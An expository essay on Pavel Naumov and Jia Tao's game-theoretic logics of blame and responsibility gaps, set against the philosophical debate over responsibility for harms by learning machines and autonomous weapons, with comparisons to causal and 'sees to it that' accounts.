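# Pavel Naumov's Logics of Responsibility and the AI Responsibility Gap

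## Two problems that share the name "responsibility gap"

A logic of responsibility is a formal system for working out which agents are responsible for a result, given who could choose what and in which order. Pavel Naumov of the University of Southampton and Jia Tao of Lafayette College have built several such systems. On their main definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it happened and the agent had a way to prevent it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) starts by noting that AI systems now drive cars and invest in stock, and may estimate civilian casualties as war robots. Naumov and Tao write that society can accept such decisions only if at least one agent is responsible for each. When no agent is responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers of technology had already used that phrase for some twenty years, mostly for a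 different problem, and solving one need not solve the other.

### Losing control of a machine that learns

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* started the philosophers' debate in 2004. Matthias begins with an ordinary condition on blame, that a person is responsible for an action only if she had control over it. By control he means that she knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision and could choose from a suitable set of alternatives. The operator of a machine normally has control because she can learn from its manual what it will do. She is therefore responsible for normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the maker. Sometimes nobody has control. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio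 signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle drops into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steers around ground that looks difficult. It falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the operator put it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route based on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias reasons the same way about an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor.

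A system that learns by trial and error has to make these mistakes, so its designer must permit them, and they aren't defects in the usual sense. Even if the lift is proven to behave efficiently in the long run, nobody controls what it does on a given morning. Human supervision wouldn't solve this, because people want these machines precisely where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one. Matthias thinks that giving the machines up is unrealistic. That leaves a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator, since neither had enough control. In a footnote he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He calls this a different point, though several of his critics think it is the main one.

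*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI made no targeting error, and its orders were clear. It had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should charge here.

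Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns will also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armies already hold officers responsible when long-range shells land off target, and Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it. The machine could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and to be punished it would have to suffer in a way that would make people feel they had seriously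 wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow saw no prospect of such a weapon. If one existed, it would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die in place of human soldiers.

Sparrow concludes that killing justly in war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemy "like vermin". He acknowledges that blameless accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes them typical, because using it is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

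### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, flatly rejects the assumption, shared by writers who want a moratorium on AI and those who hope to bridge the gap, that the technology opens one. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious but probably raises the stronger objection. He asks when the gap opens. Suppose an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle entirely on her own, makes no effort to anticipate the risks and sends it out. She can neither control nor predict what it does next, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her negligence, just as it would not excuse recklessness or malice. So a gap could open only where everyone took due care and the machine's autonomy, rather than something else, excuses them. Königs accepts that there may be such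 cases but complains that nobody has properly described them.

Matthias might offer the example of his lift, whose manufacturer did nothing careless. But then it is hard to say how the stranded executive differs from the victim of any other blameless accident. The best answer is probably that the errors of learning machines are foreseeable as a class, even though no one can foresee a particular one. Miller (2025) uses this foreseeability to argue against the gap. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the harm it does, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. Kiener (2025) goes further. He grants that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, and that this poses a real challenge, but he describes the result as an abundance of responsibility,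 with numerous agents responsible for the same harm, whereas Matthias found no one to blame.

Much of this dispute is about what the blame is for. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) hold that harms by such machines are either blameless or call for "indirect" blame, which falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators. Sparrow could accept that and still find a responsibility gap. An officer who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon has taken a wrongful risk, but that is a lesser wrong than deciding to bomb men who have surrendered, and nobody seems to answer for that decision.

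Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, tries to close the gap by logic alone. Either the weapon is a genuine decision-maker and bears responsibility itself, or it is not and responsibility falls on the people who designed and used it. Sparrow (2007) had already answered this argument with the example of child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. If children can be something between a tool and a full moral agent, perhaps machines can too. Robillard leaves no room for a middle position because he sees an AI weapon as its programmers' collective intention put into action, which is the very point Sparrow disputes. But Sparrow's example also supports holding the people who deploy such weapons responsible, since few people would excuse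 the officer who armed the children.

Königs doubts that responsibility gaps matter much, even if they exist. One worry is that people who escape blame lose their incentive to prevent harm. He answers that careless and malicious people remain blameworthy, so the incentive survives. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody can admit that one exists and deny that it matters. This objection mainly concerns how to use the word, since Königs could speak of an absence of responsibility instead and still ask what harm it does. Champagne's better argument is that engineers cannot foresee and limit the choices of a truly autonomous machine. But that argument requires autonomy in a strict, "free-will-like" sense, and he also writes that nobody has yet built a robot capable of making its own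 decisions, so by his own account the gap does not exist yet.

A decade earlier, the same philosopher had helped propose a way to fill the gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a military conflict. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even if this agreement is the person's only connection to those acts. The role brings prestige, and its holder gives up some freedom in return. This addresses the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, since an officer who volunteered has less to complain about. It is less clear that anyone can become blameworthy by volunteering. Königs distinguishes being blameworthy from having a moral duty to compensate a victim, and signing such an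 agreement seems better suited to creating the duty than the blame.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow also claimed that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned his war-crime case into an experiment. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, which left 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read about a General Smith, who sends a combat aircraft to attack a metal factory, and a pilot, who drops a bomb on surrendering soldiers. They were randomly assigned a version in which the pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and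 how far the pilot and the general were each causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held Woods, the human pilot, more morally responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. Participants blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, but still less than they blamed Woods himself. When Kneer and Christen averaged the blame for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions.

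So people leave no gap in practice. They assign about as much blame as before but move some of it up the chain of command. This is evidence against Sparrow's guess about what people find natural, at least for one story and for online samples from three rich countries. It does not affect his argument about whom it would be just to blame. Kneer and Christen see a danger in this pattern, because blaming a machine may let off a human who deserves the blame.

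### A gap among competent adults

Some of the confusion may come from the phrase itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares definitions from the ethics of technology with those from social ontology, the philosophy of groups and institutions, where the phrase also covers harm by collective agents. It finds the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The collective case has a separate history that did not begin with machines. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, trace it to Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" of 1980 and to Philip Pettit's "problem of no hands" of 2007, in which a group is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. They thought at the time that such conclusions were drawn too quickly. In 2011 they coined the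 term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from individuals' interaction but for which no one is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, showed that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can exclude voids only if it lets responsibility fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

In a void, even an investigator who knew every fact would find no one responsible. This differs from a case in which several people are responsible and the difficulty is finding out who is responsible for what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) recalls such a case, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers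 had also made mistakes.

Naumov and Tao give an example with a Senate of two members, a Republican and a Democrat, who vote by paper ballot while the Vice President waits to break a tie. Both vote yes, so the measure passes without the Vice President voting. If either senator had voted no, the Vice President might have broken the tie by voting yes. None of the three had a strategy that would have defeated the measure whatever the others did. This is a responsibility gap in the mechanism sense, because the procedure has outcomes for which no single participant is responsible, even though all three are full moral agents.

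Sparrow's aircraft is the reverse case. If the machine alone decides whether to release the bomb, it is a participant that could have prevented the massacre whatever anyone else did, so the mechanism has no gap at that outcome. There is still a gap in the moral-agency sense, because the machine is not a moral agent and so cannot be responsible, and, if Sparrow is right, no human can fairly take the blame in its place. A different voting rule might fix the senators' problem, but it would not give the dead soldiers' families anyone they could fairly blame.

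Naumov and Tao draw this distinction in their introduction and say they study the gap in the mechanism sense, where an agent may be "artificial or otherwise". In the other sense, they say, the agent lacks moral agency, as a child, an animal or, often, an AI system does. That is narrower than what Matthias had in mind. He wrote that the gap concerns the human part of the human-machine relationship, and his argument was about makers and operators who lose control.

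The two debates share the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao take it from Harry Frankfurt, who formulated it in 1969 to attack it. Matthias's control condition contains a version of it, since his responsible agent must be able to choose among alternative actions, but he also requires that the agent know the facts. The principle is ambiguous when several people decide together. The Republican senator could have voted otherwise but could not have ensured that the measure failed. Naumov and Tao begin their formal work by defining "could have done otherwise" to mean that, at some point in the process, the agent had a strategy to prevent the outcome.

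## Naumov and Tao's account: blame as an unused power to prevent

The simplest setting for this definition is one in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) introduce the definition with a shooting in California in July 2018. A four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin with a gun, and the police arrested the girl's grandfather for child endangerment, among other things. He had not meant her to die, and nothing he did made her death certain. But he could have locked the gun away, and then the boy could not have shot her. Naumov and Tao consider him blameworthy because he had the power to prevent the death and did not use it.

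### The definition

A game in their sense consists of the actions open to each agent, the possible outcomes and a list of plays. Each play pairs all the agents' actions with an outcome that may follow. In the shooting case, the grandfather is the only agent and there are three plays: he hides the gun and the girl lives, he leaves it exposed and she lives, or he leaves it exposed and she dies. The model allows for luck because the same action can lead to different outcomes.

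A coalition is any group of agents, and it may have just one member. Let φ be a statement about a play, such as "the girl is dead", and let B_C φ mean that coalition C is blamable for φ. On a play (δ, ω), where δ lists everyone's actions and ω is the outcome, the definition is:

(δ, ω) ⊩ B_C φ if and only if (δ, ω) ⊩ φ and there is an s ∈ Δ^C such that, for every play (δ′, ω′) ∈ P, if s =_C δ′ then (δ′, ω′) ⊮ φ.

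The sign ⊩ means that the statement on its right is true on the play on its left, and ⊮ means that it is false there. Δ^C is the set of joint actions open to C, P is the set of all plays, and s =_C δ′ means that the members of C do in δ′ what s prescribes. C is blamable for φ if φ is true and C had a joint action that makes φ false on every play in which C takes it. C is therefore not blamable if its best precaution would only usually have worked, or would have worked only if other people cooperated.

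The definition leaves out intention, knowledge, and whether φ is bad. Naumov and Tao planned to add knowledge later, since a person who did not know how to prevent something is hardly to blame for it.

### What follows from it

Naumov and Tao give eight axioms for this notion of blame. Some use a second symbol, N, where Nφ means that φ is true on every play of the game.

The None to Blame axiom, ¬B_∅ φ, means the empty coalition is never blamable. A coalition with no members cannot rule out any play, so it cannot rule out the play on which φ came true.

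The Joint Responsibility axiom applies to coalitions C and D with no members in common. If C is blamable for φ on some play and D is blamable for ψ on some play, perhaps a different one, then C and D together are blamable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true. For example, suppose one guard can lock the front door of a warehouse and another can lock the back. If a burglar gets in by the front, the two guards together are blamable for his getting in by one door or the other, because they could have locked both. The coalitions must not overlap because a single guard might be unable to reach both doors in time.

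The Fairness axiom is B_C φ → N(φ → B_C φ). If C is blamable for φ on one play, it is blamable for φ on every play where φ is true. This holds because C's power to prevent φ depends on the game as a whole, not on which play happened. But the result is rather harsh. Suppose the grandfather had put the gun on a high shelf and the boy had barely managed to reach it. He would be as blamable as if he had left it on the table, since in both cases he could have locked it away. Most people would probably blame him less if he had put it on the shelf.

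Under another axiom, Monotonicity, any coalition that contains a blamable coalition is also blamable. Oddly, this makes the grandfather and a neighbour who had never heard of the gun together blamable for the death. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe the standard remedy, which is to blame only a minimal group. Such a group could have prevented the outcome and contains no smaller group that could have.

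The main theorem of the 2018 paper is that the axioms and two rules of inference are sound and complete. Soundness means that every formula derivable from them is true on every play of every game. Completeness is the converse, that every formula true on every play of every game is derivable. To prove completeness, Naumov and Tao take any formula that has no derivation and build a game in which it is false on some play. Each agent in this game acts by naming a formula to veto, and a formula is false if every member of a coalition with the power to prevent it names it.

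So the axioms capture everything about this kind of blame that the formal language can express. This doesn't show that the definition is the right one, since a quite different definition could also have sound and complete axioms.

### Decisions in several steps

Many collective decisions take more than one step, and what an agent can prevent changes along the way. In such decisions, Naumov and his co-authors call an agent counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path taken, the agent had a strategy to prevent it.

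Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, applies this version to executive clemency in Montana, where a board had to recommend clemency before the governor could grant it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison. If the board rejects the petition, the prisoner also stays in prison, but the governor had no chance to free him and so is not responsible. The Fairness axiom therefore fails when a decision takes several steps.

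*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov 2026) gives another example, the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn two keys, six feet apart, at the same time. Suppose the President gives the order, both officers turn their keys and the missiles launch. All three are responsible for the launch, because the President could have withheld the order and either officer could have refused to turn a key.

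If the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible in this sense, however that came about. The President could not guarantee a launch, because either officer might refuse. Even after the President's order, neither officer could guarantee one, because each needed the other. This is true even if only one officer turned the key. The officer who refused made the failure unavoidable, and so is responsible for seeing to it, but had no action that would have made the launch certain.

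### Elected dictators

This is a gap only if someone should have to answer for a failure to launch. In their 2025 paper, Naumov and Tao look for a responsible agent whichever way a yes-or-no decision goes. They assume perfect information, which means that at each step everyone knows what happened in the earlier ones. Under this assumption, they prove that a mechanism is gap-free in this sense exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", where every path through the decision has a point at which a single agent can force either a yes or a no.

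Suppose a university must decide whether to promote a lecturer. The dean may not decide the case herself, but she chooses which member of a three-person committee will. At the start nobody can force either result, since the dean can't decide and no member can count on being chosen. Once she has chosen, that member can promote the lecturer or refuse, and is responsible either way. If the committee instead decides by simultaneous majority vote, no member can guarantee either result, so there is a responsibility gap whatever the result.

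The word "dictator" sounds harsher than its definition here. The United States Congress, treated as one agent, is a dictator over legislation by this definition because it can either reject a bill or pass it and override the President's veto.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If an agent could at some point force either result, then the agent could have prevented the actual result by forcing the other, and so is responsible for the actual result.

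The other half uses the fact that two different agents cannot hold opposite powers at the same point. If one could force a yes and the other a no, they could both do so at once, and the decision would have to be both yes and no. So if someone can force a yes and someone can force a no at the same point, they are the same agent, who is therefore a dictator.

Every path through a gap-free mechanism has a first point at which someone can force a result, since by the very end the result is no longer in doubt. If Alice can force a no at that point and follows a plan that does so, someone on the resulting path must have been able to force a yes, because there is no gap. Nobody could force anything earlier, so that person had the power while Alice could still force a no. Nobody else can force a yes while Alice can force a no, so the person must have been Alice. This is true however the others respond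 to her plan. She can therefore follow the plan for a no until she reaches a point where she can force a yes, and then switch. This gives her a way to force a yes from the point where she began, so she was a dictator there.

This argument works only for decisions with two possible results, where preventing a yes is the same as forcing a no. Suppose the committee, acting as one agent, proposes one of two candidates for a job, and the dean either appoints that person or leaves the post empty. There are three possible results, and the dean could have prevented whichever one happened, so there is no gap, even though no one can choose freely among all three at any point.

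The argument also fails if agents cannot see everything that has happened. Alice may have a plan that would work but not know which one it is, or she may be unable to tell when to switch. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give a weaker result for this case. Every "epistemic" elected dictatorship is gap-free, and every gap-free mechanism belongs to a wider class of "semi-epistemic" ones. Neither converse holds, so the gap-free mechanisms lie strictly between the two classes.

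### When only harm counts

The theorem concerns mechanisms in which someone is responsible for both results. Often only one result is a harm, and nobody needs to answer for the other, so the theorem does not show that a group must hand power to one person to have accountability.

Joseph Halpern's example of factories on a river shows the difference. Two factories each have 10 kg of a pollutant to dump, and 15 kg will kill the fish, so the fish die only if both factories pollute. If they die, both factories are responsible, because each could have saved the fish by not polluting. The mechanism is therefore gap-free for harm, and it has no dictator, since neither factory can kill the fish alone. If the fish survive, nobody is responsible for their survival, which few people would call a problem.

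The missile procedure works in the same way. Naumov calls it gap-free because he counts only the launch as undesirable, but it has a gap by the standard of the 2025 theorem. He recommends counting both results when it is a matter of opinion which is worse, as with a bill before Congress. Someone therefore has to make a moral or political judgement about the outcomes before applying the mathematics. But counting only one result does not remove every gap. The Senate with two members and a tie-breaking Vice President has a gap whether the undesirable result is that the measure passes or that it fails.

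### Closing a gap

One remedy is to make people act in a fixed order, so that those who act later know what the others did. Jiang and Naumov's example is a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man in matching colours at the opening ceremony, and each of the three owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting one another and arrive in three different colours, nobody is responsible, because no one's choice could have guaranteed a match. When Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. When she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Give-way signs impose a similar order on drivers.

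Having agents act one after another does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row needs the support of both a board and the governor to obtain clemency. Whichever acts first can block clemency by refusing but cannot guarantee it by agreeing. After a refusal, the other can no longer prevent the execution. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution.

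Shi's solution is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Her example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years for murder. By 2014 the governor supported clemency, but the board had made clear it would refuse. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had turned down the petition, nobody would have been responsible for Beach staying in prison, in either the counterfactual or the seeing-to-it sense. But the legislature and the board would both have been responsible for this gap, because the legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill and the board could have prevented it by recommending clemency. In fact, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

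Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If a gap remains at that level, one can ask who is responsible for it, and so on. Suppose three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kg of the pollutant, enough for any one of them to kill the fish. They act in alphabetical order, and each sees what the earlier ones did.

If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense, because it could have kept the fish alive. If A or B dumps, nobody is responsible in that sense. A could not guarantee that the fish would live, because B or C might dump, and B could not guarantee it, because C might dump.

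If A holds back and B dumps, B could have prevented the first-order gap, because C would have been responsible for any deaths if B had also held back. B is therefore second-order responsible. If A dumps, nobody could have prevented the first-order gap, not even A, because B might have dumped anyway. But if A had held back, either C would have been first-order responsible for any deaths or B would have been second-order responsible. So A is third-order responsible.

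| Who dumps the pollutant | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | First |
| B but not A, whatever C does | B | Second |
| A, whatever B and C do | A | Third |

In each case the first factory to dump is the responsible one, which probably matches most people's intuition. If B and C both dump, C is not responsible at any order, because by its turn the fish were going to die whatever it did.

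Someone is always responsible at some order, provided that some combination of actions avoids the harm. Shi proved that the gap disappears by an order one less than the number of possible outcomes. Jiang and Naumov found that when n agents act once each in a fixed order, the gap disappears by order n. With ten agents who each have two options, Shi's limit is 1,023 and theirs is 10.

Theirs works because some combination of actions avoids the harm. If everyone but the last agent has followed that combination, the last agent can still prevent the harm, and so has first-order responsibility if it happens. The second-to-last agent can therefore prevent a first-order gap by following the same combination. Each step back to an earlier agent raises the order by at most one, so the order is at most n at the first agent.

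Higher-order responsibility may not be what people want when they ask who is to blame. Jiang and Naumov compare it to the case of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise, the chair is second-order responsible. The chair has done something wrong, but failing to assign a task is a different wrong from failing to carry it out, and the link to the original harm becomes more indirect with each further order.

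Redistributing control over the decisions among the agents can also close some gaps. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give an efficient algorithm that finds such a redistribution whenever one exists.

### How hard it is to find a gap

Checking a small mechanism for gaps is easy. One draws the decision as a tree and works back from the end, marking the points from which each agent can prevent the harm. Shi showed that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, but the tree can be enormous. Thirty agents with two options each can act in more than a billion combinations, even if a short formula describes which combinations are harmful.

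Jiang and Naumov proved that, for mechanisms described by such formulas, checking gap-freeness is Π₃-complete. The 3 refers to the three layers in the question. *For every* harmful combination of actions, *is there* an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm *for every* choice by the agents who act later? A Π₃-complete problem is as hard as any problem with these three layers. They conclude that no efficient procedure exists. This depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check).

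Each further order of responsibility adds two layers, so deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete. Second-order responsibility has five layers and third-order has seven. Checking that every harm has exactly one responsible agent takes only two layers, so it is easier than checking that every harm has at least one, even though the condition is stricter.

These are worst-case results, and many large mechanisms are easy to judge. For example, when a million people vote at once and the majority wins, we can tell without running an algorithm that no single voter can guarantee the result.

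## How the account differs from causal and "seeing to it" definitions

Most people would still say that a voter on the winning side has some responsibility for the result. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures this responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1, based on what caused the result rather than on who had the power to prevent it.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern describe a situation with variables and "structural equations", which give the value of one variable in terms of others. For example, an election with eleven voters has a variable for each vote and one for the winner, and an equation makes Mr B the winner if he gets at least six votes. To find out what would have happened if someone had voted differently, they change that person's variable, keep the other equations and work out the winner again.

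On the simplest theory of causation, a vote caused Mr B's victory if he would have lost without it. This works if he beats Mr G by 6–5. If he wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, so the theory implies that nobody's vote caused his victory. Halpern and Judea Pearl had solved this problem by allowing changes to other facts first. If five of the other voters had switched to Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So all eleven votes are causes. (Their full definition has further conditions to exclude false causes.)

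The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the agent's act decisive. At 11–0, k is 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6. At 8–3, each has degree 1/3. At 6–5, all six supporters have degree 1, so the degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. Voters who oppose Mr B always have degree 0.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records only who threw, both throws are causes, with degree 1/2. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is the only cause and can have degree 1. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage, because people can argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do. Naumov and Tao's games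 also depend on a modeller's choices, such as which actions to count as available to each agent.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility, given the situations she thought possible before she acted and how likely she thought each one was. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. His degree of responsibility may be 1, but his degree of blame is 0 if he had no idea that the drug could do this. A lawyer might reply that the medical literature contained a warning, and calculate the degree of blame from what the doctor should have believed.

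Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, so they do not claim to settle moral responsibility. They consider President Truman partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly would also require knowing what else he could have done.

### The same election as a game

Naumov and Tao do not discuss this election, but their definition implies that no single voter is responsible for Mr B's victory at 11–0, because the other ten could have elected him anyway. No single voter is responsible at 6–5 either. Any one of his supporters would have defeated him by switching, given how the others voted, but none could have ensured his defeat regardless of how the others voted.

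Any six voters are blamable as a coalition, since they could all have voted for Mr G. In a 6–5 vote, only one of the 462 groups of six consists entirely of Mr B's supporters, and some consist of one supporter and all five opponents. Under the Fairness axiom, how a group's members voted doesn't affect whether the group is blamable. Blaming only minimal groups wouldn't exclude any of these, because no five voters could have guaranteed Mr B's defeat, so every group of six is minimal.

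Naumov and Tao accept in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) that a blamable group can include people who did nothing wrong. They mention a headline that blamed millennials for the decline of American cheese, which leaves open that some millennials like it. But headlines about generations are imprecise, and someone who voted against Mr B could reasonably object to being included in a group of six that is to blame for his victory.

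The accounts differ mainly on what "could have prevented it" means. For Naumov and Tao, the agent must have had an act that would prevent the outcome whatever the others did. Chockler and Halpern keep the others' acts as they were if the agent's act was decisive. If it was not, they change as few of the others' acts as they need to make it decisive, and the more acts they change, the lower the agent's degree of responsibility.

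Each reading probably suits a different purpose. People designing a procedure may want someone to be able to stop a harm without relying on anyone else, and they can use Naumov and Tao's definition to check whether anyone can. An investigator who already knows how everyone voted has less reason to ask what would have happened if they had voted differently. When the count is 6–5, a supporter can hardly deny that her vote affected the result.

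### Chances and costs

There is also a middle course, which is to consider how likely the others are to act in various ways. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act a that the agent chose with each alternative a′. The degree of blameworthiness of a for an outcome, relative to a′, is:

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

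Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is after a than after a′, or 0 if it is no more likely. The costs of the two acts are c(a) and c(a′), and N is larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. The agent's overall degree is the highest degree given by any alternative.

Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would not save the first five, but it would cut the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, an agent who leaves it alone has degree 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the others. On Naumov and Tao's definition, the agent is not blamable even for the sixth death, because pulling the lever might not have prevented it. That seems too lenient, since most people would blame someone who passed up an 80% chance of saving a life when it required no sacrifice.

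The cost term covers cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing, and Bob could have prevented the death, so δ is 1. But Bob's degree can still be close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his life.

*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) adds cost to the game-based account. It starts with a 2011 case in Foshan, China, where a van hit a two-year-old girl and eighteen people passed by before someone helped. She later died. In the paper's logic, a coalition is blamable "with degree s" if the outcome happened and the coalition could have prevented it at a cost of at most s. A lower s means more blame, because prevention would have required less sacrifice.

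Cao and Naumov count the full cost of prevention, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the extra cost compared with what the agent actually did. Suppose a passer-by is on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his sick child, and helping the girl would mean paying 1,000 yuan towards her medical bill. Helping her instead of buying the wheelchair would cost him nothing extra, so he gets no credit for the sacrifice on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Cao and Naumov think the full cost is fairer to him, but they prefer the extra cost for a company that spent too little on safety when a little more money would have prevented an accident.

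Groups are difficult for this approach too. Suppose many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to expect the others to overfish, each has a very low degree of blameworthiness, perhaps far less than an equal share. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose degree would be close to 1. This is similar to blaming a coalition, and it leaves open how to divide the blame among its members. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility could help but do not work out how.

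*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes game-based accounts that divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a formula that gives each member of a group the average of what they add to it, over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Applied to Naumov and Tao's blamable coalitions in the election, the formula would give every voter 1/11 of the blame, including those who voted against Mr B, because the definition of group blame ignores how people voted.

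### Seeing to it

Another tradition, STIT logic (for "sees to it that"), studies what an agent's choice makes certain, rather than what the agent could have prevented. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury in about 1100. When Belnap wrote, many philosophers followed Donald Davidson in treating actions as a kind of event. Belnap preferred an operator that turns one sentence into another, such as "the door is open" into "Jones sees to it that the door is open". One can negate the new sentence or put it inside a longer one, which Belnap argued is necessary to understand sentences like "Jones refrained from buttering the toast".

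In STIT logic, several possible histories run through each moment, and an agent's choice rules out some of them. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The Deliberative Stit*, say that an agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history compatible with her choice and false in some other history through the same moment. The second condition means that no agent can see to it that a necessary truth holds, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

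Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, use a similar definition and compare it with blame. They imagine parents trying to keep a baby from crying. In one game, the mother could guarantee that the baby stays quiet, but she chooses an action that leaves it to chance, and the baby cries. She is blamable for the crying but did not see to it. In another game, her action makes the crying certain. A different action might have kept the baby quiet, but none would have guaranteed it. In this game she sees to the crying but isn't blamable for it.

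### What the agent knew

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* adds a knowledge requirement to the original definition of blame. In its example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car could avoid the truck by either braking or accelerating, but she cannot tell which would work because she doesn't know the truck's exact speed. She brakes, and they collide. The original definition makes her blamable because she had a strategy that would have prevented the collision. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the strategy work in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. Under the new definition, the driver is not blamable, but a self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio would be.

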